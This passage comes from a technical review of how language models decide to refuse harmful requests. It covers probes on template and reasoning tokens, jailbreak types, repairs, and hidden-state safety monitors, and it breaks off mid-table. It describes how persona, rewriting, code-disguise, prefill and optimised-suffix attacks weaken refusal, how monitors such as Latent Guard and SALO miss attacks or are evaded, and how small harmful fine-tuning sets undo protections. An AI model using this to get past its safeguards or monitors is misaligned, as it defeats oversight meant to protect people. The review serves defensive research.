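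Using a different probe, *First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the drop at the first generated token instead. It compared each of DeepSeek's distilled models, which learned to reason by imitating a larger model's output, with an ordinary chat model from the same family. It scored both models using refusal vectors taken from the chat model. Their scores stayed fairly close while they processed a harmful prompt, but at the first generated token the reasoning model's score fell while the chat model's stayed high.

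They measured how much the gap between the two scores widened at that token, relative to the average size of the scores. If the chat model's score stays at 4 and the reasoning model's falls from 4 to 0, the gap grows by 4 and the average size is 3, which gives 133 percent. The measured figures were 189 percent for the Llama pair, 20 percent for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen pair and 100 percent for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen pair.

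This drop may mostly reflect how the two kinds of model begin their responses. The chat models often open a refusal with "I'm sorry", and the method selected attention heads by their effect on the choice between "Sure" and "I". The reasoning models nearly always open with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they end up refusing. In the deep layers, words that open refusals became less likely in both cases. The Llama-based reasoning model also showed a drop on harmless requests. Since the drop appears whatever the outcome, it can't be the point where the model decides.

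Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, avoided the problem of moving one probe around by measuring separability afresh at each position:

$$J(t) = \frac{\|\mu_R(t) - \mu_C(t)\|^2}{\operatorname{tr}\,\Sigma_W(t)}$$

One measure of how well hidden states separate runs that end in refusal from runs that end in compliance is the squared distance between the two groups' averages, divided by the spread within the groups. In four reasoning models, this ratio was high at the first reasoning token, fell through the middle and rose again at the end.

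The valley can appear even if the refusal signal doesn't change. Halfway through the reasoning, each run has a different word at the same position, which increases the spread within groups. If the squared distance stays at 4 while the spread grows from 4 to 16, the ratio falls from 1 to 0.25.

| Study | Source of the reading | Pattern on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* | One probe, trained at the final token | High during reasoning, then a drop at the end in poorly aligned models |
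| Yang and colleagues | Vectors from a related chat model | Drop at the first generated token |
| Ri and colleagues | New comparison at each position | High at the start and end, low between (harmful and harmless requests together) |

The first two rows include the same two DeepSeek models, so the shape of the curve depends heavily on the probe. Weng and colleagues found that the feed-forward layers in Qwen models contribute little towards refusal until just before the answer, which also fits poorly with a steady intention to refuse.

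### Holding the request fixed

Ri and colleagues used a probe to predict eventual refusal from the hidden state of the first reasoning token, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95. The word itself predicted almost nothing. Within the prompt, predictions were weak until near the end and then improved sharply. They excluded template tokens from this analysis, so the improvement came at the end of the request. This is expected, because the causal mask prevents earlier tokens from seeing the rest of the request.

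But a probe that predicts refusal accurately may not show where the model makes the decision. Some requests are clearly worse than others, and a probe can use that difference to predict refusal well even if the model decides much later. Holding the request fixed and varying only the reasoning avoids this problem.

Yamaguchi and colleagues did this with 2,446 prompts. For each prompt, they generated five reasoning texts, and from each text five final answers. They compared the standard deviation of the compliance scores over all answers to a prompt with the standard deviation among answers that shared the same reasoning:

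| Model | Same prompt | Same prompt and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

The averages somewhat overstate the effect of the reasoning. Suppose a model refuses 24 times out of 25 and complies once by chance. The standard deviation over all 25 answers is 0.196. Within the groups of five, it is 0.4 for one group and 0 for the others, which averages to 0.08. The standard deviation therefore falls by more than half even though the reasoning made no difference.

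Individual prompts give much stronger evidence. Some prompts drew both refusals and compliance, but answers that followed the same reasoning text almost always agreed. One request for help with identity theft got average scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0 from five reasoning texts. If each answer were an independent coin toss, the answers would agree within all five groups about once in a million prompts. For these requests, the prompt and its template clearly hadn't determined the outcome.

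To find where in the reasoning the decision is made, Yamaguchi and colleagues took 32 such prompts for each of two models. They kept the first sentence of a reasoning text and let the model write the rest ten times, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the answers usually stopped varying early, often after one sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, the variation decreased gradually over the whole text.

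They then gave the Llama model different opening sentences for the same request. Openings with nearly the same meaning could lead to opposite outcomes. The table shows average compliance over 15 runs, first for the Llama model that wrote the openings and then for DeepSeek's Qwen-7B model:

| Request | Opening takes on the task | Opening mentions someone asking |
|---|---|---|
| Identity theft | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.13 |
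| A hoax website | 0.60 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Insults aimed at a classmate | 0.99 / 0.93 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

In these examples, the model tends to refuse when it starts by describing a person with a request, and to comply when it starts on the task as if the task were its own. The pattern isn't strict, since an opening about working out how to "educate someone" on identity theft scored only 0.18 in the Llama model. The results transferred well to the Qwen model, perhaps because both models learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, though Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

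Yang and colleagues also found that making the reasoning start with the word "Safety" reduced harmful answers from 37 to 4 percent in the Llama model and from 49 to 20 percent in the Qwen model. Longer safety phrases were no more reliable. As with Hu's patches, the added word can affect every later token through attention, so its effect doesn't show that the model decides at that position.

These early turning points are probably less common than the selected prompts suggest. Ri and colleagues found that switching reasoning on or off left the majority outcome unchanged for 70 to 97 percent of prompts. When they fixed the first 20 percent of a reasoning text and generated the rest repeatedly, the answers nearly always agreed. They also found places where the text shifted between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, but 71 to 92 percent of these shifts had no significant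 effect on the answer, often because the model was already almost certain to refuse or comply.

GPT-OSS-20B appears in both studies, but its decision settles gradually in one and early in the other. The choice of prompts probably explains the difference, since Yamaguchi and colleagues selected cases where the reasoning determined the outcome, while Ri and colleagues averaged over a much wider set. The contrast between GPT-OSS-20B and the Llama model is harder to explain. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning to reason about safety policies, while the Llama model learned by imitation, but the two also differ in size and design.

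### Back to the fixed tokens

Resampling shows that the cliff doesn't reliably mark where the outcome is settled. If the opening sentence already makes DeepSeek's Llama model almost certain to comply, a high refusal score later in the reasoning can't mean that the decision is still open. More likely, the model continues to recognise the harm, and the probe detects its compliance only at the end-of-thinking tokens.

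However, resampling can't show that those tokens do nothing. It changes only the text that the model samples. The end-of-thinking tokens are the same every time, and the preceding text determines their hidden states. Even if the model worked out its decision entirely at those tokens, holding the reasoning constant would still hold the result constant. Like Hu's patches, resampling shows what the outcome depends on, which can be far from where the model computes it.

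A patching experiment could test whether the end-of-thinking tokens carry the decision. The same request can produce one reasoning text that leads to refusal and another that leads to compliance. Researchers could copy the model's internal states at the end-of-thinking tokens from the refusing run into the complying one, leaving the words of the reasoning unchanged. If the model then refused, those states would carry enough of the outcome to override the reasoning before them. If it began to refuse and then returned to helping, the later words of the reply would still depend directly on the reasoning.

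Even the completed reasoning doesn't always determine whether the model refuses. In the two DeepSeek models, about half of the average variation in compliance scores remained after Yamaguchi and colleagues held the full reasoning text fixed. Some of this variation reflects how detailed the harmful answers were, since the score includes detail. But the model may also reach the end-of-thinking tokens with only a probability of refusing, and the first words of the reply then settle whether it does.

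## What reliance on the template means for robustness

If a model's refusals depend mainly on a few fixed tokens, an attacker only has to prevent the model from detecting harm at those tokens, even if it detects the harm elsewhere. Leong and colleagues showed that altering template information alone can undo refusal, but their intervention required access to the model's internals. Most jailbreaks change only the text of the request, and they may succeed for reasons unrelated to the template.

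The three explanations predict different failures. If the template is a workspace, an attack should succeed by disrupting how the model collects information there. The danger would still be detectable at the request's words but missing from the summary at the template. If training tied refusal to the template, failures should be most common in situations the training examples didn't cover, such as partway through a reply. If the template only passes on a decision made earlier, the mistake should already be present at the request's words, and strengthening the template wouldn't correct it.

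### The harmfulness signal under attack

Leong and colleagues compared successful and failed attacks inside Llama-3-8B. They built a difference-in-means probe for every layer and template position, and set its threshold halfway between the average scores of ordinary harmful and harmless requests. They measured the share of attack prompts that scored above the threshold.

In failed attacks, this share started low at the last template tokens, rose sharply in the middle layers and levelled off near the figure for ordinary harmful requests. In successful attacks, it rose only modestly and was lower than normal at every template position. Failed attacks therefore seem to weaken the signal of harm only in the early layers, while in successful attacks the signal never becomes strong.

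The difference in the middle layers is the most informative part of this result, since a difference at the final token in the last layers is expected. The probe may also measure refusal rather than harmfulness, because *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* uses the same kind of direction, taken from the last template token, to represent refusal. A weak signal at that token could mean that the model recognised the harm but didn't turn it into a refusal.

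*HARC* distinguishes these cases by measuring harmfulness at the request's last token and refusal at the template. In layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B, three kinds of successful attack had different effects:

| Kind of attack | Harmfulness at the end of the request | Refusal at the template | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to play a persona | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
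| Rewrites the request to sound acceptable | Below the level of harmless requests | Present | Strong |
| Disguises the request as code | Close to harmless requests | Close to harmless requests | Moderate |

The persona attack fits the idea that refusal fails at the template, since the model still represents the request as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal without changing whether the model represents the request as harmful. The code attack fits the relay view better because the signal is already missing at the end of the request, so no single explanation covers both attacks.

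The rewritten requests are harder to explain, because the model answered them even though the refusal signal was present at the template. Leong and colleagues tested the same kind of attack and found a weaker signal at the template whenever an attack succeeded. The two results may be compatible, because one study averaged the signal and the other counted how often it crossed a threshold. Suppose harmless requests score 0 on average, harmful ones score 10, and the threshold is 5. If every rewritten request scores 3, their average is above the harmless level, but none crosses the threshold.

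The strong signals during the reply suggest that a model can detect harmful text while writing it, even if it failed to detect the harm in the request. The size of those signals is less certain, because *HARC* measured each kind of attack at the reply token where its signal peaked.

### Detaching refusal from the template

A repair may remove a model's reliance on the template, or it may only add something else for refusal to rely on. Repeating Leong and colleagues' patching on the repaired model would test this directly. If replacing the template's values still undid refusal, the model would still depend on the template. Studies of repairs mostly measure attack success instead, so the best available evidence is how each repair works.

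Leong and colleagues made refusal possible at any point in the reply. They had found that a template probe from a middle layer also separated harmful from harmless replies over the first 50 tokens. During generation, they used such a probe to check each hidden state and added the harmfulness direction whenever the score passed a threshold:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \alpha d \quad \text{if } x_i \cdot d > \lambda$$

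Here $d$ is the direction, $\lambda$ the threshold and $\alpha$ the strength of the push. With $d = (1, 0)$, $\lambda = 2$ and $\alpha = 5$, the state (3, 1) becomes (8, 1), while (1, 1) stays as it is. The method turns a moderate sign of harm into a strong one, which makes the model refuse. The table shows attack success before and after:

| Kind of attack | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
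| Fixed persona prompt | 89.3% to 0% | 0% to 0% |
| Automatically generated suffix | 62.3% to 5.7% | 29.6% to 3.1% |
| Request rewritten by another model | 94.3% to 11.9% | 56.6% to 16.2% |

These are large reductions, but the model still makes its own first decision as before. The repair adds a second check that uses a direction taken from the template, so part of the dependence on the template has moved to the probe. The method also needs some sign of harm to amplify. In successful attacks, the signal dropped at the first reply token and stayed low, so the threshold has to be low enough to catch weak signals. A low threshold could interrupt harmless replies, and attack success rates don't measure how often that happens.

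The three attacks were standard ones, and none was designed to avoid the probe. An attacker who knew about the probe might do better.

### Training refusal deeper into the reply

Qi and colleagues changed the model itself. They had found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, which can make a harmful answer improbable without making the rest of it any less likely once it has started. If $h_1$ is the first token of a harmful answer and $h_{>1}$ the remainder,

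$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose training cuts the probability of an answer's first token to 0.001 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 0.9. The full answer then has a probability of 0.0009, but if the first token is already in place, the model completes the answer with probability 0.9.

To lower the second factor, they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on replies to 256 harmful requests. Half the time the reply refused immediately, and otherwise it switched to a refusal after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. To preserve the model's helpfulness, they also trained it on its own earlier replies to ordinary instructions.

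Given a prefill of 40 tokens from a harmful answer, the trained model continued harmfully 4.5 percent of the time, down from 57.0 percent. Attacks that added an optimised suffix to the request succeeded 18.4 percent of the time, down from 36.5 percent. The model's win rate in a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

The repair worked best against the attack that its training examples resembled. It trains the model to refuse from later positions but does not change how the model makes its first decision at the template. This may be why the suffix, which acts on the request, remained more effective.

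Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why ordinary training mainly changes the first tokens of a refusal. Once a refusal has begun, a base model can already predict most of what follows. If it gives the correct next token a probability of $p$, the training signal on that token's score is $1-p$. The signal is therefore 0.95 for a first token with a probability of 0.05, but only 0.05 for a later token with a probability of 0.95.

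The proof assumes that these probabilities approach 1. In the two Llama models tested, the probability of the exact next token levelled off at around 0.5, where the proof's bound no longer constrains the result. Later tokens therefore contribute less to training, but not as little as the theory suggests.

They also tested whether deeper training had removed the weakness or moved it. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat further training of three kinds, then placed 25 to 100 tokens of harmful text either at the start of the reply or partway through a refusal. The table shows how often the model went on to produce harmful text, from the shortest passage to the longest:

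| Further training | Harmful text at the start | Harmful text partway through |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% to 84.3% | 76.6% to 85.8% |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 3.8% to 20.9% | 18.4% to 34.3% |
| Refusals after harmful text at varied places | 6.5% to 21.2% | 2.7% to 5.9% |

The second row is a version of Qi and colleagues' method. It helped at both the start and the middle of the reply, but much less in the middle, where its training examples had no harmful text. Some of the weakness had therefore moved from the start to the middle. The mid-reply attack is also the closest thing to a test against an informed attacker, because Lyu and colleagues designed it with the limits of the earlier repair in mind.

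For the third row, Lyu and colleagues sampled 32 places in a refusal for each example and trained on the one where the model was most likely to continue the harmful text. This method had an advantage because it was tested on the kind of attack used in its training. But it also helped against an attack on the request, reducing the success rate of an optimised suffix from 34.5 to 2.5 percent. They present it as a first implementation, and it hasn't been tested against attackers who search for the positions it covers least well.

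Varying the first words of refusals may give a different kind of protection. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) finds that training sets with repeated refusal openings can concentrate refusal in a few internal directions. It measures this with stable rank, which for a matrix with singular values $\sigma_i$ is

$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\max_i \sigma_i^2}$$

Singular values of 4, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of about 1.1, because one direction dominates, while three equal values give 3. Training on replies with diverse openings can raise the stable rank and make removing a single refusal direction less effective. This supports the training view, since changing the training replies changes how the model represents refusal. However, the change spreads refusal over more directions, not necessarily over more tokens.

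### Linking recognition to refusal

*HARC* is also the name of a repair, which trains the model so that harmful requests produce both a harmfulness signal and a refusal signal. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the request's last token and the harmfulness direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the similarity between the template state and the refusal direction. For a harmful request, the loss is

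$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

with a margin $m$ of 0.5. If the two similarities are 0.6 and 0.1, the loss is 0.4, all from the missing refusal signal. For harmless requests, training pushes both similarities to zero or below. A similar loss applies to the average hidden state over the first 32 tokens of the reply, and further terms train explicit refusals and keep harmless replies close to the original model's.

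Across four kinds of attack, the average harmfulness score fell from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen2.5-7B. These scores are a judge's marks from 1 to 5, rescaled to 0 to 1, so 0.092 doesn't mean that 9.2 percent of attacks succeeded. Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones also fell, from 10.9 to 3.5 percent.

Ordinary refusal training on the same data reduced Llama's harmfulness score to 0.157 but raised false refusals to 23.9 percent. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of linking the two signals, because ordinary training also lacked the term that keeps harmless replies close to the original. The lack of that term alone could account for much of the difference in false refusals.

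The repair helped least against requests disguised as code, where the score fell only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama. These requests produced little signal in either direction, so the training had almost nothing to strengthen. The relay view predicts this failure, because a stronger link at the template can't help if the model hasn't detected the harm.

*HARC* strengthens the refusal signal at the template and adds a second one in the reply, so it isn't designed to reduce the model's reliance on the template. Training at only the prompt or only the reply lowered harmfulness by a similar amount, but the two versions differed in which attacks they handled best. Robustness can therefore improve without training the template states directly. The main advantage of training at both places was fewer false refusals.

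The team didn't test *HARC* against attackers who knew which directions it links. When they tested it against attackers who could retrain the model, about 160 harmful examples were enough to undo the protection. They suggest a narrow change is easier to reverse than one that reshapes the hidden states more broadly.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *LLM-VA*, describe a similar repair that needs no such training run. They calculate changes to the weights directly, so that the direction for deciding to answer lines up with the direction for judging a request safe. They aim to reduce both jailbreaks and false refusals, because adjusting only the willingness to answer tends to reduce one but increase the other.

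### Repairs for reasoning models

Reasoning models have a second set of fixed tokens at the end of the reasoning, where some models show a refusal cliff, a sharp drop in the refusal score. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* selects the safety training examples with the largest drop, $I - I'$, where $I$ is the highest refusal score during the reasoning and $I'$ is the score at the end.

The paper gives two figures for how much data this requires, 1.7 percent in the abstract and 1.3 percent in the introduction. The results support the first. The method used 700 of about 40,000 examples, which is 1.75 percent. The table compares it with the alternatives on two distilled DeepSeek models:

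| Training data | Examples | JailbreakBench, 8B / 7B | WildJailbreak, 8B / 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 32.0% / 31.2% | 19.0% / 38.0% |
| Chosen by cliff | 700 | 5.0% / 3.0% | 6.0% / 6.0% |
| Chosen by a language model | about 5,600 | 4.0% / 1.5% | 6.5% / 1.8% |
| Everything | about 40,000 | 2.5% / 1.0% | 2.0% / 1.0% |

Training on the small set achieved most of the improvement, though training on the full data still produced safer models. With the small set, both models also kept slightly more of their accuracy on a broad knowledge test. The comparison doesn't show that the cliff is a good guide for choosing training examples, because it didn't include a control of 700 examples chosen at random. Any few hundred examples might do nearly as well.

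This method selects training requests whose refusal signal disappears at the end-of-thinking tokens, so it probably restores the signal there and leaves the model dependent on those tokens. The researchers tested the repaired models on existing benchmarks, not on attacks designed for those models, and the WildJailbreak test came from the same collection as the training examples.

Another approach is to have the model decide whether to refuse before it starts reasoning. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that distilled DeepSeek models were much safer on WildJailbreak with reasoning switched off. Ri and colleagues had found that switching reasoning off rarely changed the usual outcome, perhaps because the two studies used different prompts.

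Chen and colleagues trained a reasoning model instead of adding a safety instruction to its prompt. They collected the refusal decisions of a safer model, such as the same model with reasoning turned off, and trained a small classifier to predict them. They then added a temporary output layer to the reasoning model and trained it to match the classifier's estimate from the hidden states of the input. At the same time, they trained the model to refuse harmful requests immediately and reason normally about harmless ones. They removed the extra layer after training.

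The full method reduced attack success in the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 66.0 to 5.4 percent on StrongReject, a set of harmful requests. Ordinary training without the extra layer reduced it to 11.2 percent. The layer mattered more on WildJailbreak, where attack success fell from 64.4 percent to 53.6 percent after ordinary training and to 18.8 percent with the full method. False refusals of ordinary requests rose from 4.0 to 11.4 percent in this model, but fell in two of the other five.

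This repair moves the decision from the end of the reasoning to the end of the prompt, so the template in front of the reasoning may matter more. But the extra layer's input was an average over the whole input, so its training signal reached the request's words as well as the template. Without a patching test, we can't tell which of these positions the trained model relies on.

The main tests used transfer attacks, which are jailbreak prompts taken from attacks on other models. The results show that the repair generalises to unfamiliar prompts, but not that it withstands someone who can keep adjusting a request to the repaired model. On WildJailbreak, 14.0 to 24.8 percent of prompts still succeeded, depending on the model.

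### Protecting refusal during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning threatens all these repairs, because anyone who can train the model further can change how it refuses. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and after six updates its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 87.9 percent. The largest changes were in its predictions for the first few reply tokens. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that this kind of fine-tuning barely affects the model's internal judgement of harm. The training seems to break the step from recognising harm to refusing.

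One response is to keep the model's dependence on the opening tokens but make it harder to exploit. Qi and colleagues added a penalty that held the model's predictions for the first five reply tokens close to their original values and constrained later ones much less. After full fine-tuning on the harmful examples, Llama gave harmful answers 4.6 percent of the time with the penalty and 88.9 percent without it. For Gemma-7B, the figures were 1.9 and 81.6 percent. The penalty can also make fine-tuning less effective for some legitimate uses. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, Llama solved 37.4 percent of them with the penalty and 41.7 percent without it.

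Liu and colleagues used sink divergence instead, which compares how much attention a head gives the sink in harmful answers and in refusals. During fine-tuning, they penalise every head whose divergence $d_h$ is positive:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{H}\sum_h \max(0, d_h)$$

where $H$ is the number of heads. Two heads with divergences of +0.04 and −0.02 give an average penalty of 0.02, because only the first counts. After training, more than 96 percent of heads had shifted towards negative divergence.

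They mixed harmful examples into a set of mathematics problems, at one in ten, and measured the share of unsafe replies to new harmful requests:

| Model | No defence | Best rival defence | Sink penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 27.6% | 14.8% | 8.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.3% | 9.5% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% | 17.2% | 11.3% |

The sink penalty clearly outperforms other defences in two models but only slightly in Gemma, where it also left the model less accurate at mathematics than the best rival defence did. The penalty lowered Llama's rate of unsafe replies from 15.1 to 5.5 percent even when the training data contained no harmful examples, so it does more than stop the model learning from such examples.

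The penalty applies to attention across the whole prompt and answer, not just the template. It may make refusal more durable without changing which tokens refusal depends on.

Both fine-tuning defences assume that a company controls the training and the attacker supplies only data. Someone with the model's weights could fine-tune the model without either penalty. Even when using the company's service, an informed attacker could choose examples to get around the defence. Liu and colleagues took the attack data and the harmful examples for their penalty from the same collection, so their main results don't test the defence against such an attacker.

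## Where to read a model's state when monitoring it

None of these repairs stops every attack, so developers also use monitors, which flag harmful requests or replies. Some monitors are separate language models that read the text. Others are probes that read the protected model's hidden states, which adds little computation because the model produces those states anyway. The choice of which token or tokens to probe determines how early a probe can flag a problem, and it affects whether the probe detects harm or only a coming refusal.

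### The end of the request

The last token of the request is the first position that can reflect all of it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* introduced a monitor called Latent Guard that reads there, because harmful requests looked harmful at that token even when the model went on to answer them. It compares a new request with the average hidden states of two small sets, typically 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones that it answered:

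$$s(x) = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\left[\cos\big(h^{(l)}, \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmful}}\big) - \cos\big(h^{(l)}, \mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmless}}\big)\right]$$

Here $h^{(l)}$ is the request's hidden state at layer $l$, each $\mu^{(l)}$ is the average for one set, and $L$ is the number of layers. Latent Guard flags the request if the score is zero or more. For example, if the two similarities average 0.7 and 0.6, the score is 0.1, so Latent Guard flags the request.

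With Qwen2, Latent Guard detected 75 percent of harmful prompts that used persuasion, such as giving a legitimate-sounding reason for the request. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier from Meta, detected 17.8 percent. But these prompts were all harmful and each system used its own threshold, so the comparison favours whichever system flags prompts more readily.

A later test made the false alarms equal. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, studied 15 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used 2,248 reworded requests. The harmful ones included slang, persuasive arguments and jailbreak wrappers, and the harmless ones had alarming words or the same kind of wrapper. For each model, they set the monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless requests as the model itself refused,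 typically 4.5 percent:

| Monitor | What it reads | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | | 32% |
| Latent Guard | Last token of the request | 23% |
| Latent Guard, moved | Last template token | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text of the request | 40% |

Latent Guard caught fewer harmful requests at its intended position than the model refused without a monitor. Llama Guard 3 also ranked harmful requests above harmless ones more reliably than Latent Guard did in every model, including when the harmful requests used persuasion. The two studies used different models and prompts, but the second study's comparison is fairer.

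The end of the request contains more information than Latent Guard extracts. A linear probe trained there on 2,000 examples of each kind caught 31.5 percent, about the same share as the model refused. It was also clearly better at ranking persuasion prompts by harm than a text classifier trained on the same examples.

Mishra and colleagues also cast doubt on some of the evidence that led to Latent Guard. To find harmful requests that models "accepted", the original team had removed the template tokens after the request. When Mishra and colleagues repeated this on 18 models, refusals fell mainly because the replies became incoherent, and the models didn't comply more often. In Llama-3-8B, the number of requests counted as accepted rose from 39 to 226, but most of the replies to the additional requests weren't real answers.

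### A probe that reads the refusal

Moving Latent Guard to the last template token nearly doubled the share of harmful requests it caught. At that token, though, its score mostly reflects whether the model is about to refuse. Mishra and colleagues describe a monitor's score as a mixture:

$$s = aJ + bP + \varepsilon$$

where $J$ is a judgement of how harmful the request is, $P$ reflects the model's probability of refusing, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. If $b$ is large, the monitor fails when the model does. A persuasive argument that makes the model less likely to refuse also lowers the monitor's score, and a harmless request that the model wrongly refuses sets off an alarm.

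This error is hard to see in ordinary accuracy figures. Suppose a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests and answers every harmless one. A probe that only predicts refusal would catch 95 percent of the harmful requests with no false alarms, but it would miss the five that the model answers.

To expose the error, Mishra and colleagues looked at requests that one model refused and another answered. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the chance that model A's monitor scores a request A refused above one it answered, among the requests on which A and B disagree. Their measure is

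$$\Pi = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

If both monitors gave identical scores based only on the request, a value of 0.7 for A would mean 0.3 for B, because B answered whatever A refused, and $\Pi$ would be zero. If each monitor tracked its own model's behavior and had a value of 0.75, $\Pi$ would be 0.5. For Latent Guard, $\Pi$ was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 at the last template token. $\Pi$ was 0.45 for the model's own probability of opening with a refusal.

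In one harmless request, a user asked for synonyms of "happy" that they could "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, and Latent Guard flagged it only from the model's state at the end of the request, apparently because of the word "murder". Gemma-3-12B refused it, and Latent Guard flagged it only from the model's state at the template.

The choice of layer and the training data matter as well as position. In roughly the first 40 percent of layers, Latent Guard's score at the template was as independent of refusal as its score at the end of the request. Training a template probe on more examples labelled by harm also weakened the link between its score and refusal, with $\Pi$ falling from 0.25 to 0.12, but the probe then caught fewer harmful requests than the model refused. No layer at either position gave Latent Guard a score that was both independent of refusal and better than the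 model's own refusals at detecting harmful requests.

Some of the template's advantage comes from the study counting refusals by matching stock phrases. An audit of 135 harmful requests that this method counted as answered found harmful help in only 13 replies. Many of the extra requests that reading the template caught therefore probably received partial refusals or refusals in unusual words. Some of the failures it caught were real, since three or four of the 12 flagged replies that Mishra and colleagues sampled complied outright.

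Even a monitor that doesn't copy the refusal can miss the same requests as the model. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, wrote 647 harmful requests in three ways, from indirect to blunt. Gemma-4-31B answered 340 of the indirect versions at least once in eight attempts, but only 12 of the blunt ones. Karne set seven monitors to flag 1 percent of 10,000 ordinary harmless chats and measured what they caught. These are some of the results for the indirect versions:

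| Monitor | What it reads | Refused requests caught | Answered requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | Last token of the request | 66% | 24% |
| Linear probe | Last token of the request | 67% | 21% |
| Attention probe | Whole input, including the template | 71% | 22% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 26% | 4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 63% | 55% |

Reading the whole input didn't help, because softer wording weakened both the model's internal signal of harm and its tendency to refuse. This is compatible with the low value of $\Pi$ at the end of the request, because a mildly worded request can look harmless to both the monitor and the model without either depending on the other. The best monitor for answered requests was gpt-oss-safeguard, a separate 120-billion-parameter model that judges text against a written policy.

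### The tokens after the harmful word

Hu and colleagues found that patching the state just after the harmful word could trigger a refusal more often than patching the last token. A monitor can't read only that position, because the harmful word's location isn't known in advance. They therefore built SALO, a detector that scans every token of the prompt across about ten middle layers. It applies small learned filters, each covering three layers and two, three or five neighbouring tokens, and keeps each filter's strongest response.

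They trained SALO on about 5,500 prompts from two public safety datasets after removing those marked as jailbreaks. They set its threshold to give 10 percent false alarms on XSTest, whose harmless requests resemble harmful ones. They expect a much lower rate on ordinary traffic but didn't measure it. The table shows the share of harmful prompts detected in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B:

| Attack | SALO, Qwen / Llama | Linear probe, Qwen / Llama | Last-token direction, Qwen / Llama |
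|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0% / 98.3% | 99.0% / 93.4% | 50.4% / 13.3% |
| Prefilled reply | 99.4% / 98.8% | 96.5% / 87.3% | 42.3% / 16.9% |
| Optimised suffix | 88.3% / 85.4% | 82.9% / 64.2% | 0.0% / 0.4% |
| Automatically rewritten prompt | 98.8% / 100.0% | 99.2% / 98.8% | 61.2% / 18.0% |

The last-token direction is a poor baseline because it missed half or more of the plain harmful requests, so its collapse under a suffix attack doesn't mean that every template probe would fail. The linear probe is a better comparison. SALO does much better than the linear probe on suffix attacks in Llama, but only slightly better in Qwen. When Hu and colleagues averaged responses over tokens instead of keeping the strongest one, detection of rewritten prompts in Llama fell from 100 percent to zero.

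The causal mask is a good reason to read the hidden states at the harmful words. An attacker's suffix comes after those words, so it can't change their hidden states, whereas the template tokens come after the suffix and can attend to it. However, SALO also reads the suffix, and it can learn to treat some features as signs of a harmless request. An attacker could add those features to lower the score.

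Hu and colleagues tested this on 70 harmful prompts, with an attacker who knew the detector and optimised a suffix against it. Detection fell from 98.6 to 84.3 percent. The share of prompts that produced harmful content also fell, from 25.7 to 7.0 percent, often because the suffix destroyed the meaning of the request. Only one prompt both evaded SALO and got an answer, and it asked for a review of a product the user had never tried. The attack ran for 50 steps and put heavy weight on evasion, so a longer or better balanced search might be more effective.

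SALO also depends on the model understanding the request. If the model doesn't decode a prompt written in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, there may be no sign of harm to detect. Hu and colleagues recommend decoding such input first or adding a filter that reads the text.

### Reading during the reply

Sometimes the harm becomes clear only as the model writes its answer. The template probe that Leong and colleagues used to trigger refusals can monitor the reply without retraining, but it needs a low threshold because the signal there is weak in successful attacks.

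In *Any-Depth Alignment*, single reply tokens separated harmful from harmless text less clearly as the reply got longer. The paper therefore introduces two runtime checks that use an assistant header. The first inserts the header at regular intervals in a temporary copy of the conversation and applies a linear probe to it. The second lets the model write up to 20 tokens after an inserted header and looks for a refusal. This check needs no training or access to hidden states, so it can also work with a closed model.

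The next table shows results for Gemma-2-9B. In the harmful tests, the reply already contained 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The harmless tests used normal generation.

| Test | Model alone | Lookahead | Header probe |
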